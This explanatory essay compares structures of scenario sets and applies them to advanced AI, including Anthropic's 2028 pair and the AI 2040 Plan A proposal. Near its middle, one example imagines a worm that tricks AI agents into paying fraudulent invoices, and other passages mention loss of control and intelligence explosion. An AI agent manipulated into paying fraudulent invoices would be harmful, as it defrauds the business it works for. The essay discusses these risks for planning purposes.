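# How the Structure of Future Scenarios Shapes Strategic Decisions about Advanced AI

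## What scenario sets are and how their structures differ

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for the future by working through imagined versions of it instead of relying on a single prediction. Armed forces adopted it in the mid-twentieth century, and oil companies and environmental agencies followed. Governments, AI companies and campaign groups now use it to plan for advanced AI, meaning systems that can take over much of people's skilled work. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, not a prediction that it will. A scenario set is the group of scenarios that a decision-maker considers together.

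Anyone writing a set of scenarios has to decide how they will differ. For example, the government of a mid-sized country with no leading AI company might have to decide in 2027 how to prepare for rapid AI progress by 2030. Its advisers could write one hopeful future and one grim one, describe the country they would like to live in, combine different outcomes of several uncertainties into scenarios, or tell a single story month by month. Each structure would give ministers different information, even if the same advisers worked from the same facts.

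### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, in a way that someone can later score. "There is a 30% chance that unemployment here passes 10% before the end of 2030" is a forecast. In 2031 anyone can look up the figure, and a forecaster who makes many such statements builds a track record. A scenario might describe the same rise in unemployment, along with the layoffs that caused it and the election that followed, without predicting that any of this will happen or saying how probable it is. Its purpose is to get the ministers who read it to consider what they would do if it did happen.

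In the talk *Political-Military Scenarios*, RAND analyst DeWeerd (1967) argued that one mistake ruins a prediction of a single event, whereas the credible parts of a well-built scenario make up for a weak one. A scenario should still contain no unexplained leaps or contradictions, and the writer should explain what changed wherever its world differs from the present one. Whether a scenario seemed likely mattered less to DeWeerd. In 1940 the American officer Matthew Ridgway wrote an opening for a war game in which Japan attacked the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. Fellow officers objected that the event was too improbable to be worth an exercise, but Japan attacked a year later.

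Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, counted the words in 77 published definitions and found more agreement than they expected, given how often writers on the method complain that there is none. The definitions tended to share six features: a scenario lies in the future, concerns forces outside its users' control, is possible and internally consistent, takes the form of a narrative, belongs to a set, and differs meaningfully from the others in that set. Most of the definitions came from the school of practice associated with the oil company Shell, so the agreement may partly reflect their shared origin.

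Some authors define scenarios more broadly. In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) count forecasts as a type of scenario because many practitioners use the term that way, though they concede that the method's founders would have objected. The narrower usage, which excludes forecasts, is more helpful here because readers need to know whether an author is predicting or imagining to tell what would count as evidence against the author's account.

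### From RAND to Shell

The usual account starts with Herman Kahn, who joined RAND, then the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947 and, according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, founded a think tank of his own, the Hudson Institute, in 1961. The word itself came from the theatre and the film studios. Kahn's explanation, which Roger Pielke Jr. quotes in The Honest Broker's *Hits and Misses* (2025), was that RAND's researchers chose it "to deglamorize the concept": a scenario was only a more or less imaginative sequence of events, and nobody was obliged to take it seriously. (Soldiers may have got there first. DeWeerd remembered a general asking for the "scenario" of a recent military event in the summer of 1944, and thinking that the general was joking.)

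Kahn wrote out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (2009), Kahn insisted that these were hypothetical and attached no probabilities to them. Their purpose was to supply conditions, and the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) describes the early RAND scenarios as states of the world in which rival weapons systems or strategies would have to perform. DeWeerd gave an example of what happens without such conditions. In a war game with no opening scenario, the player for Britain answered a Soviet threat by moving the British army to Colorado.

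Pierre Wack brought the method into business. Around 1970, at Shell's French company, he tried Kahn's approach on two uncertainties outside the company's control: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil market or go on favouring national firms. Two possible outcomes for each uncertainty gave four scenarios. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) criticises this first attempt because combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting strategies.

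The exercise did teach Wack's team to separate what was uncertain from what was already settled, which Wack called "predetermined elements". For example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, the flood that will reach the cities downstream some days later is no longer uncertain. On this view, a good set keeps the predetermined elements the same in every scenario and varies only what is uncertain. Shell adopted scenario planning across the group in 1973. Its planners had tried to prepare managers for an oil shock, and the one that came that autumn made the method famous.

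Crossing two uncertainties nevertheless became the standard method for building scenarios. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop and colleagues (2007) regretted that most practitioners did not know this method was only one of more than two dozen.

### Four ways to build a set

Börjeson and colleagues sort scenarios by the question a user wants to answer: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a particular target. The structures that matter most in planning for AI are used to answer the last two questions, though someone writing a single detailed story may also be tempted to predict what will happen.

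A **two-scenario set**, also called a dichotomous set, consists of two opposed futures, often a good one and a bad one. For the government preparing for 2030, the good future might have AI systems that speed up medical research and public services while displaced workers find new jobs. In the bad one, office workers lose their jobs to the same systems faster than they can retrain, and criminals use the systems to shut down hospitals. A two-scenario set can also contrast fast progress with slow progress, and a minister might reasonably not know which to hope for.

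A **normative scenario** describes a future that its authors want. The advisers would begin with the country they hope to see in 2030, perhaps one in which every hospital uses AI safely and a regulator can inspect any powerful system sold there. Then they would reason backwards to a sequence of steps with deadlines, a procedure called backcasting. Inspections in 2030 require trained inspectors in 2029, which requires a law and a budget in 2028, which requires a minister to start drafting in 2027. The International Energy Agency publishes normative scenarios for how the world's energy system could meet the goals of the Paris climate agreement, alongside "outlook" scenarios based on current policy.

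A **multi-axis set** combines the possible values of two or more critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome and whose course is unknown. The advisers might cross the speed of AI progress (fast or slow) with access to the best systems (a few foreign companies hold them, or anyone can download them). That gives four futures, including a difficult one in which progress is fast and anyone can download the best systems. The number of combinations is the product of the number of values for each uncertainty, so it grows quickly as uncertainties are added. Adding relations between the great powers, with three values (a treaty that halts the training of larger systems, loose cooperation, or open rivalry), gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. Five uncertainties with three values each give 243.

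Morphological analysis is the systematic way to handle such large numbers of combinations. Analysts list all the combinations, compare the values in pairs, and remove every combination that contains a contradictory pair. For example, an effective treaty that halts training contradicts fast progress, at least if progress depends on larger systems, which removes two of the twelve combinations. The analysts then choose a few of the remaining combinations to write up. The exclusions worth debating are those based on judgements about how the world works rather than on logic.

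A **trajectory narrative** is a dated, step-by-step story of how AI develops. AI 2027, published in 2025, is the best-known example. For the government's question, such a story might begin in March 2028, when a foreign company uses its AI systems to do most of its own research. By September its new model does the work of a tax adviser for a few cents an hour, and in January 2029 the country's largest accounting firm stops hiring. Each event has to cause or permit the next, so the writer must specify a mechanism and a speed, whereas someone writing a four-way set can just say "fast". A single story is a set of one, which fits badly with the definitions that Spaniol and Rowland collected, but decision-makers do receive such stories and plan with them.

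Real scenario sets mix these structures. A trajectory narrative can have two endings, and the good scenario in a set of two is often a normative scenario that isn't labeled as one.

### Events outside control and the decision-maker's own choices

Whichever of the four structures a set has, its scenarios may differ because of events the decision-maker cannot control, such as how fast foreign laboratories advance, or because of what the decision-maker does, such as whether the government acts early or delays. Only scenarios that differ by outside events can test a choice, because a test requires examining the same choice under several conditions that it did not create.

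Suppose the government has three options, and its advisers score each out of ten in two futures that differ only in the speed of AI progress abroad. The scores are invented.

| Option in 2027 | Result if progress is fast | Result if progress is slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a large AI agency now | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Rely on existing regulators | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Found a small agency with legal power to expand quickly | 6 | 6 | 2 |

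An option's regret in a given future is the difference between its result and the best result available in that future. If progress is fast, the best available result is 8, so the small agency has a regret of 8 − 6 = 2; if progress is slow, its regret is 7 − 6 = 1. The small agency is not the best choice in either future, but it is the robust option, the one that does acceptably well in all or most of the futures considered. The ministers can see this only because they have a result for every option in every future.

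Suppose the advisers write two scenarios, "Prepared" and "Unprepared", both with fast progress. In the first, the government founds the large agency and does well. In the second, it relies on existing regulators and does badly. The ministers see outcomes scored 8 and 1. The pair leaves out the small agency and the future in which the large agency is an expensive mistake. In many good-and-bad pairs, luck also differs between the scenarios. The government that chooses well also gets cooperative companies and safety problems that turn out to be easy, so readers can't tell how much of the good outcome came from its choice.

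Scenario writers have long been tempted to favour one option. DeWeerd listed the legitimate uses of a military scenario, then described a "far more dangerous and objectionable" one, which was to make a favoured weapon or strategy look good. Wack's team at Shell did the opposite in 1973. Convinced that the oil supply would be disrupted, they added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, and used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too soon. Five years was the typical time to bring a new oil facility into service, and fifteen the time to pay it off.

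Classifications of scenarios use various names for the distinction between outside events and the decision-maker's own choices. FoAM's *Scenario methods* lists the types that Börjeson and colleagues proposed, which include "external" and "strategic" scenarios as separate kinds of exploration. The Finnish research centre VTT reviewed almost 400 articles and arranged scenarios in a grid by purpose (exploring or reaching a goal) and content (the system itself or its surroundings). The grid separates the question of whether a future is wanted from whether the decision-maker can bring it about. Normative scenarios usually depend on the decision-maker's own choices, because they are meant to find the steps to a desired future. Multi-axis sets usually vary outside events, but an adviser can also make "strong or weak regulation" an axis, which is a choice for the government that writes the regulations.

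What counts as an outside event depends on who is deciding. A company's release of a powerful model is a choice for the company and an outside event for most governments. A limit on training imposed by the US government is likewise a choice for that government and an outside event for everyone else. In *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy*, a guide from the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, Dammers, van 't Klooster and colleagues (2019) warn that policy and independent developments are harder to separate in public life than in business, and that a government can often influence what it cannot control. In such cases, the advisers can split the factor in two, treating their own country's vote on a treaty as an option and other countries' votes as part of the future.

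### Four meanings of better foresight

People who recommend one scenario structure over another usually say that it improves foresight, which can mean several things. In *Predicting, deciding, learning*, Hulme and Dessai (2008) asked whether the climate scenarios published for the United Kingdom between 1991 and 2002 had succeeded. They separated three kinds of success: whether the future turned out as envisaged, whether good decisions followed, and whether people found the scenarios engaging and learned from them. To compare structures, it helps to narrow learning to judgement, which researchers can measure, and to separate decisions from their results. This gives four tests of a structure: predictive accuracy, judgement, decisions, and the results of those decisions.

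**Better judgement** means that after using a scenario set, people notice possibilities they had missed and are less overconfident. For example, about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% chance should happen. Researchers can test this by giving different sets to similar groups and comparing their answers, but whether participants enjoyed the workshop is not evidence of better judgement.

**Inclusion of the future that arrives** is a property of the set itself and can be judged only afterward. In 2031, someone can ask whether any of the scenarios resembled 2030 in the respects that mattered to the decision. Vague scenarios pass this test more easily. Almost any 2030 will fit somewhere in a grid of fast or slow progress and closed or open access, while a story with monthly dates will almost certainly get some of them wrong. A fair comparison therefore requires deciding in advance which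 features count and how closely they must match. Normative scenarios are harder to test because the future they describe may fail to arrive only because nobody took the steps toward it.

**Better decisions** make better use of what people knew at the time. An assessor would check whether the ministers considered more than one option, tested their options against futures they disliked, and prepared to change course.

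**Better results** are better outcomes for the country, such as fewer people out of work or fewer successful attacks on its hospitals. Crediting the scenarios with these outcomes requires a comparison with what would have happened without them, and luck also affects the results. If the government founds its small agency and AI progress then turns out to be slow, it scores 6 in the table. A government that never thought about the matter and left everything to its existing regulators would have scored 7.

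## The case for two contrasting futures

People who use pairs of scenarios consider their main advantage to be that they show a decision-maker more than one future with the fewest scenarios. A minister who reads two stories can still describe both to a colleague a month later. If one ends well and the other badly, the minister can see what is at stake and will ask which decision leads to one rather than the other. The minister also has no moderate scenario to adopt as a forecast.

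### Why Shell settled on two

Much of the evidence for these advantages is testimony from Shell. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) draws on interviews with almost every surviving veteran of the company's scenario work. Shell's first sets had six or seven scenarios. By the mid-1970s three was common, but managers tended to pick the "middle way" as their best guess, which brought back the single forecast that scenarios were supposed to replace. From 1989 Shell usually wrote two, and Wilkinson and Kupers, who had both worked there, thought managers found pairs easier to use and remember. A textbook quoted on the marketing blog Business901 gives much the same account of Shell's experience, in which people given three scenarios expect one of them to be "the forecast".

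This claim rests on practitioners' experience rather than measurement, although researchers have run experiments on best-case and worst-case pairs. That experience also supports pairs less firmly than it seems to. A middle scenario appears when the writers place all their scenarios on one line, such as a low, a medium and a high oil price. Shell went back to three scenarios in 2005 without creating a middle. Its planners assumed that societies want efficiency, social cohesion and security but cannot fully have all three, so each scenario favoured two of these aims at the expense of the third (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, 2005). The four scenarios of a two-by-two grid have no middle either. Readers given only two scenarios can still plan for a future halfway between them.

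Shell's planners mostly avoided pairing a good future with a bad one because, as Wilkinson and Kupers put it, there is "nothing to learn in heaven, and no one wants to visit hell." *Scenarios as a Tool for the 21st Century* (Davis, 2002) describes the pairs Shell wrote instead. In the 1992 pair, countries either embraced globalisation, freer markets and new technology ("New Frontiers") or resisted them ("Barricades"). The 1995 scenarios differed on whether American-style individualism or government-led cohesion would prove the better way to embrace these changes. An oil company could do well or badly in any of these worlds.

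Davis, who headed Shell's scenario team, reports that the managing directors required each of the more than 50 planning units to show that its strategy held up against the group's global scenarios. The 2001 pair contrasted a world that a global elite runs for efficiency with one in which countries develop in their own ways. Davis concluded that a company would need trusting relationships with staff, customers and suppliers in both.

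Shell's record in the 1990s also shows how successive pairs of scenarios can cover a narrower range of futures. Cornelius and colleagues describe how the planners built the 1995 pair on "New Frontiers" and the 1998 pair on the individualist scenario of 1995. Each time they assumed one scenario and split it in two, so they no longer considered the world of "Barricades", where countries resist globalisation. In 1999 protesters in Seattle helped to bring down a round of world trade talks. Cornelius and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with the 1998 scenarios, and they list the backlash against globalisation among the developments that Shell had underestimated, although its planners had described something similar in 1992.

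### Scramble and Blueprints

Shell's (2008) two scenarios for the world's energy system up to 2050 came closer to a good future and a bad one. In "Scramble", governments compete for energy supplies and turn to coal and biofuels. They put off saving energy until supplies run short and cutting emissions until climate shocks force them to act. In "Blueprints", coalitions of cities, companies and governments put a price on carbon dioxide early, which pays for cleaner technology. The world uses 769 exajoules of energy in 2050 in "Blueprints", compared with 880 in "Scramble".

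Jeremy Bentham, who introduced the scenarios, wrote that neither world was ideal and both were feasible. The planners had heard every combination of reactions when they discussed the two with outside groups, so readers evidently did not all prefer the same one. But in the foreword to the same booklet, Shell's chief executive, Jeroen van der Veer, called the outcomes of "Blueprints" "the best hope for a sustainable future".

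Van der Veer went further in Project Syndicate's *Two Energy Futures*. He conceded that Shell did not traditionally prefer one scenario to another, but then listed what governments would have to do to bring "Blueprints" about. They would need to agree on a global approach to emissions trading and support carbon capture. "Blueprints" assumes that 90% of coal and gas power plants in developed countries will have carbon capture by 2050, though no plant had it when he wrote. At the least, he wrote, companies should earn carbon credits for the carbon dioxide they store.

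Companies could use the two stories to test their plans, while governments could read them as advocacy for a policy. In EarthSky's *Jeremy Bentham on scenario planning for crucial choices in uncertain times*, Bentham calls them "two major patterns of choice", and most of the choices belonged to governments. A Shell manager had to treat climate policy as an outside event, so the manager could check whether a proposed oil-sands project would make money with and without a carbon price. For a government minister, the booklet was a case for introducing that carbon price.

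### Anthropic's two worlds for 2028

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *2028*, a widely discussed pair of AI scenarios, on 14 May 2026. President Trump was visiting China at the time and Congress was debating export controls, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes.

Anthropic's argument starts with compute, the advanced chips that companies need to train and run AI models. The United States and its allies make far more of it than China does. According to one analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Yet Chinese models are not far behind American ones, which Anthropic attributes to two workarounds. Chinese companies smuggle in American chips or use them remotely in foreign data centres. They also copy American models through distillation,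 which means training their own models on the American models' answers. They collect these answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

In the first scenario, American policymakers have stopped both practices. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China has no model comparable to that year's best American ones until 2029 or 2030. American AI supports the world economy, democracies set the rules for its use, and Washington has leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance.

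In the second scenario, policymakers have left the loopholes open. Chinese models are a few months behind, but China compensates by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Its military hackers break into critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer countries, offering AI that is cheaper and good enough.

Three kinds of policy separate the two worlds:

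- closing the gaps in controls on chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment;
- restricting Chinese access to American models and punishing distillation;
- promoting exports of American AI.

Anthropic writes that if the United States and its allies act now on the first two, it "may be possible to lock in" the lead of 12 to 24 months. The first scenario omits this hedge and takes the lead as given. The conclusion is also unhedged, with Anthropic writing that policymakers' decisions this year "will determine the future of transformative AI".

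This pair of futures is effective by its users' standards. A member of Congress could retell it in a minute and would know which future each vote is supposed to lead to. AI 2027 similarly has two endings. If Anthropic is right that policy this year will determine which future we get, a clear contrast is also a fair way to present the choice, since extra scenarios would make an urgent decision less clear.

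Anthropic's pair of scenarios is addressed to American policymakers, and the two worlds differ in what those policymakers do. A sceptical reader would want to check whether policy determines the outcome, and the pair doesn't help with that. Putting policy and outcome on separate axes shows the two combinations that Anthropic did not write up.

| | American lead of 12–24 months in 2028 | Chinese models a few months behind in 2028 |
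|---|---|---|
| **Controls tightened** | Anthropic's first scenario | Omitted: the controls fail |
| **Controls not tightened** | Omitted: the lead grows anyway | Anthropic's second scenario |

To test tighter controls, a set of scenarios would instead vary how much Chinese companies depend on American chips and models. Tightening would be worthwhile if they depend on them heavily, but if they can manage well without them, it could damage relations and encourage China to build up its own chip industry, for little gain. Anthropic's second scenario also combines two policies, since it follows if policymakers either fail to build on the lead or loosen the existing controls. It therefore doesn't show what would happen if the controls stayed as they are.

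The pair would be more useful to the government of a mid-sized country with no leading AI company. That government does not control American export policy, so it could ask how a plan to run its hospitals on American models, or on cheap Chinese ones, would turn out in each world. But it would still have to separate the effects of American policy from those of the other things Anthropic varies along with it, such as how quickly China adopts AI.

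### The futures that Anthropic left out

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes seven of Anthropic's assumptions, including that there are only two scenarios. Ding considers it a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to authoritarian repression taking hold around the world, and compares it to the earlier belief that the internet would spread democracy. Ding also doubts that the world will divide into American and Chinese AI, since the American company Perplexity, for example, lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a footnote, Ding adds that someone with more time could usefully sketch several alternatives more likely than Anthropic's two.

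Ding's other main objection is that AI will take time to affect national power. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and Ding expects AI to spread slowly too. If AI needs ten years to have that effect, the long-term drawbacks of export controls matter more, including the risk that they speed up China's own chipmaking. Anthropic appears not to have replied publicly. In a comment, a reader who admired Ding's book objected that Ding was too dismissive of the idea that AI systems could improve very quickly by helping to develop their successors. That objection looks stronger now than it did in May. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. But even if the models improve rapidly, armies and hospitals may still take a long time to reorganise around them.

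Some evidence supports the omitted future in which tighter controls fail. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two or three months, down from earlier estimates of 12 to 14, and questions whether denying China compute can preserve a lead. Anthropic would answer that the gap is small because of smuggling and distillation. Better enforcement should widen the gap if Chinese companies caught up mainly by evading controls, but it might hardly change the gap if they caught up mainly through their own engineering. In September, Amodei still expected the gap to widen. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes a prediction that the proposed measures would widen America's lead significantly "over the next 3-5 years". Policymakers who had read a scenario in which the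 controls fail would at least have had to ask what else would protect the American power grid from Chinese hackers.

The scenarios also omit a future in which the United States leads with unsafe systems. Four months after the 2028 scenarios, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks, including loss of control of AI systems, could keep up. It also warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. The leading AI companies in Anthropic's first scenario are all American, but there are several of them, so they would still have commercial reasons to race. The bad outcomes described in Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) include catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power among a few people. All of these could happen even if the United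 States were two years ahead.

Anthropic argues that an American lead would be safer because companies and governments are more likely to skip precautions in a close race. Ding is not convinced, and cites a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams to the race increases the danger at low levels of capability but reduces it at higher levels. The model describes an idealised race and doesn't show that a narrow American lead would be safer. But it does mean that a scenario set should treat being ahead and being safe as separate questions.

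Anthropic also raises, but sets aside, the question of whether countries can stay politically stable while AI transforms their economies. Neither scenario includes a United States that has the best models but faces mass unrest over lost jobs, or a deal between two roughly equal powers. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily complained in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) that Anthropic had urged Washington to adopt tougher measures instead of dialogue. Anthropic does support talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but it believes they would go best if the United States had a large lead.

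Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has since divided the future differently in a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). He expects society to drift towards either communism or the world of the video game Cyberpunk 2077. In the first, AI greatly raises living standards, while in the second, a few technology companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI. Liu invites readers to guess which would follow if Anthropic held the lead forever. Anthropic focuses on which country will lead and recommends export controls, whereas Liu focuses on who will be able to use the best systems and concludes that everyone should have open, cheap access to them.

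### A pair that turns on an outside uncertainty

The technology publisher O'Reilly built a pair of scenarios for 2026 and beyond around a question whose answer its readers, mostly software developers and businesses, cannot control. In one, AI is an "economic singularity". Within the decade it can do most of the mental work that people do now, and owners of capital take a much larger share of income. The other comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" that is powerful but will take businesses decades to absorb because of integration costs, regulation, security problems and the complexity of real work.

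O'Reilly's writers list signs that would point to one future or the other. Widespread job losses across several industries, or data centres that stay busy for years, would suggest the singularity. Company projects that never get beyond the pilot stage would suggest that the current investment is a bubble. The writers also look for strategies that would work in either future. For example, a company shouldn't depend on AI services that investors are subsidising, because its profits would vanish if the subsidies stopped. It should also consider running smaller models on its own machines, in case electricity shortages make the largest ones scarce and expensive.

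A pair like this works best when one uncertainty dominates and the outcome falls somewhere between the two scenarios. Shell had some success with this approach after the 2008 financial crisis. Its *Signals & Signposts* reports that events had so far fallen between the company's two recession outlooks, one severe but short and the other deeper and longer. Shell still kept a third scenario, a depression, which its planners considered unlikely.

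O'Reilly's writers concede that the most likely outcome is between the two, with AI perhaps transforming coding while physical work changes slowly. They also doubt that the contrast is the most useful way to look at the future. Most of their practical advice comes from ten narrower "what if" questions, several of which hardly depend on which scenario is right. A worm that tricks AI agents into paying fraudulent invoices or a political backlash that ends in taxes on computing power could hit a company in either future.

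## The case for starting from a future people want

A company can prepare for both of O'Reilly's futures without caring which one happens. Governments and campaigners usually do care, and they can influence the outcome. People who favor starting from a future they want argue that a government can't learn from a set of possible futures what goal to work towards, or what to do first to reach it.

### Working back from a goal

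The Canadian energy researcher John Robinson introduced the word "backcasting" in a 1982 article on energy policy and set out the method more fully in *Futures under Glass* (1990). Energy planners at the time mostly projected demand from past trends and planned power stations to meet it, which was little help to a government that wanted to break the trend. Robinson proposed describing a desirable energy system some decades ahead, then working backwards to find out whether it was physically possible and which policies would lead to it.

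Suppose the government of the mid-sized country wants all 400 of its hospitals to be able to treat patients for three days without their AI systems. Its advisers could backcast in four steps:

1. **State the wanted end.** Every hospital passes a three-day test by the end of 2030. A goal such as "resilient hospitals" would be too vague to work back from.
2. **List the conditions it needs.** Staff must know how to work without the systems, and they must be able to read patient records offline.
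3. **Work back to the first action.** Trainers can prepare ten hospitals a month, so the training takes 40 months and has to start by September 2027. Hiring the trainers takes nine months, so it has to start by December 2026.
4. **Check feasibility.** If ministers wait until January 2027 to start hiring, the last hospitals will be ready a month late. The ministers can pay for more trainers, move the deadline or lower the goal.

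In Robinson's own version, analysts also study the social and environmental consequences of the desired future and list the factors that policy cannot change. An adviser who skips that list can make almost any goal look achievable by assuming those factors will turn out well.

### Mont Fleur

The best-known public scenario exercise to include a future people wanted took place in South Africa during the negotiations to end apartheid. In 1991 and 1992 a team of 22 politicians, trade unionists, academics and business people met at Mont Fleur, a conference centre near Stellenbosch, to discuss what the country might be like in 2002. Adam Kahane, then a planner at Shell, ran the workshops.

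The team's four scenarios followed from three questions. If the white government and its opponents failed to negotiate a settlement, the result was "Ostrich". If they settled but the transition was slow and indecisive, a weak coalition scared off investors ("Lame Duck"). If the transition went well but the new government spent more than it could afford, the economy boomed and then crashed ("Icarus"). The country reached "Flight of the Flamingos", in which everyone rises slowly and together, only if it avoided all three failures.

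The team plainly wanted the flamingos scenario, but it asked what could happen instead of backcasting from that future. It presented the flamingos as the outcome left if the country avoided three mistakes. Politicians therefore got three things not to do and much less detail on how to make growth and equality rise together.

The workshops, the four stories and the team's presentations to political parties and other groups are well documented, but nobody can isolate what Mont Fleur contributed to the cautious budget policy that the African National Congress (ANC) government adopted in 1996. According to a later legend, the project persuaded the ANC to avoid ruinous spending. Two members of the team, Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, did become finance minister and governor of the central bank. But Manuel later said that Mont Fleur did not lead directly to the policy, though some of the thinking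 went back there. ANC leaders were also hearing warnings about spending from investors, international lenders and other South African scenario projects.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed scenario of an AI future people want is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027. Its goal is to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything and also faster and cheaper. In its introductory post, *AI 2040*, the group writes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not act. Plan A delays it until 2040. Hamamoto (2026) summarises the scenario year by year in *What Is AI 2040?*.

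| Year | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2027–28 | Congress passes a transparency law that changes little, and AI dominates the presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States proposes a deal and China accepts. They declare their AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause the training of new models |
| 2030 | AI research restarts under the deal's rules, and most of the world has joined |
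| 2035 | AI matches top human experts in every field, and the countries pause again |
| 2040 | Regulators are confident enough in the AI systems to allow superintelligence |

The reasons for each step in the team's story are easier to follow backwards. To build a safe superintelligence, researchers must first solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, thinks this would take years even with expert-level AI systems doing much of the research. Rival countries will wait that long only if each can check that the other is not racing ahead in secret. That requires knowing where the chips are, so the deal begins with chips.

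Chips are a good place to start because few factories make the advanced ones, most of which end up in enormous data centres. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, gives the team's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Data centres that train new models would then have to publish their research, but customers' conversations with AI systems would stay private. This openness would let companies in many countries catch up, which the team wants because it fears that a few firms or one government could otherwise gain too much power.

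Alexander also explains why the team doesn't aim for a later date. Arms-control agreements tend to break down, and the last major nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could become dangerous after a decade or more. And as chips and algorithms improve, people will eventually be able to train dangerous systems on hardware too small for inspectors to find.

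In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the American government could start now by tracking chips, hiring AI experts, protecting whistleblowers and limiting the share of computing power that companies use for research. It could also encourage companies to build devices that verify what a data centre is doing. He estimates that the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars. Without the devices, inspectors could only confirm that the chips were switched off, so AI services would stop too.

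Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the proposal as "slow everything down". That summary is easy to misread, because the team expects the economy to double roughly every year in the 2030s even with the delay, and expects only 8% of Americans to have jobs by 2036 or 2037.

### Which parts are predictions

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". Kokotajlo told the law and security site Lawfare that the team assumes the American government follows its advice. The team doesn't make the same assumption about other countries, which, according to Alexander, behave naturally and try to thwart the United States when they have reason to.

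The scenario therefore contains many predictions, but they are conditional on the recommendations being followed. For example, the team recommends paying citizens a dividend from the wealth that AI creates. In the story, foreigners receive much less than Americans. Kokotajlo would prefer equal payments in the long run, but predicts that American politicians would not agree to them.

Readers have struggled to tell the two apart. Richard Ngo, who gave feedback on drafts, made this complaint in a critique called "Selective Optimism", which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team saw the problem before launch and wrote a supplement on its assumptions, but that they could have been clearer.

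### Whether the deal could hold

Some critics reject Plan A's premise. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who doubts that superintelligence would be nearly as powerful as the team supposes. Mowshowitz disagrees with Lee, but accepts that anyone who expects no superintelligence soon should oppose the plan, because it would impose burdens for no benefit.

Others accept the premise but doubt the deal. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson worries about what would happen if it collapsed. The deal holds back AI software while companies keep building data centres, so computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors. Davidson uses the team's estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power would make the explosion about five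 times faster. A hundredfold increase would make it about 25 times faster, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo guessed a factor of three instead of five, which would still shorten the year to four or five days by 2040.

The team's safeguard is to let each country destroy the other's new data centres. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Both would also install switches that let the rival shut the data centres down. If the deal broke down, the new data centres would be lost and the world would return to roughly the computing power it had in 2029.

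Davidson doubts that either government would use the switch. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to be attacked in return. Here the same fear would discourage a government from punishing a cheat, since it would also lose its own data centres, and eventually most of its robots and factories. Kokotajlo replies that frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and that a switch is less likely to start a world war. This addresses the risk of war better than the risk that a government hesitates for a few days while its rival builds superintelligence. Davidson is broadly sympathetic to the plan but would rather freeze the supply of chips at first and let the software improve slowly.

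The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, American regulators want to ban a Chinese technique that lets AI systems learn on the job. The president phones Xi Jinping, and the two bargain and threaten until Xi agrees. The critic points out that countries sign agreements partly to avoid this kind of confrontation, and that they would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without rules for disputes. The Plan A team replied that even a deal with so little structure would improve on the present, and invited better designs. The critic answered that the lack of structure would deter governments from signing, a point the reply had not addressed.

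The same critic doubts that China would want the deal. The team expects China to sign because it is losing the AI race, but China leads in batteries, robots and many other industries and may not feel that it is losing. The team conceded that its argument would be much weaker if China caught up, but added that the United States would then have more reason to sign. If Asia Society is right that China is only two or three months behind, China's motive is already weaker than the scenario requires.

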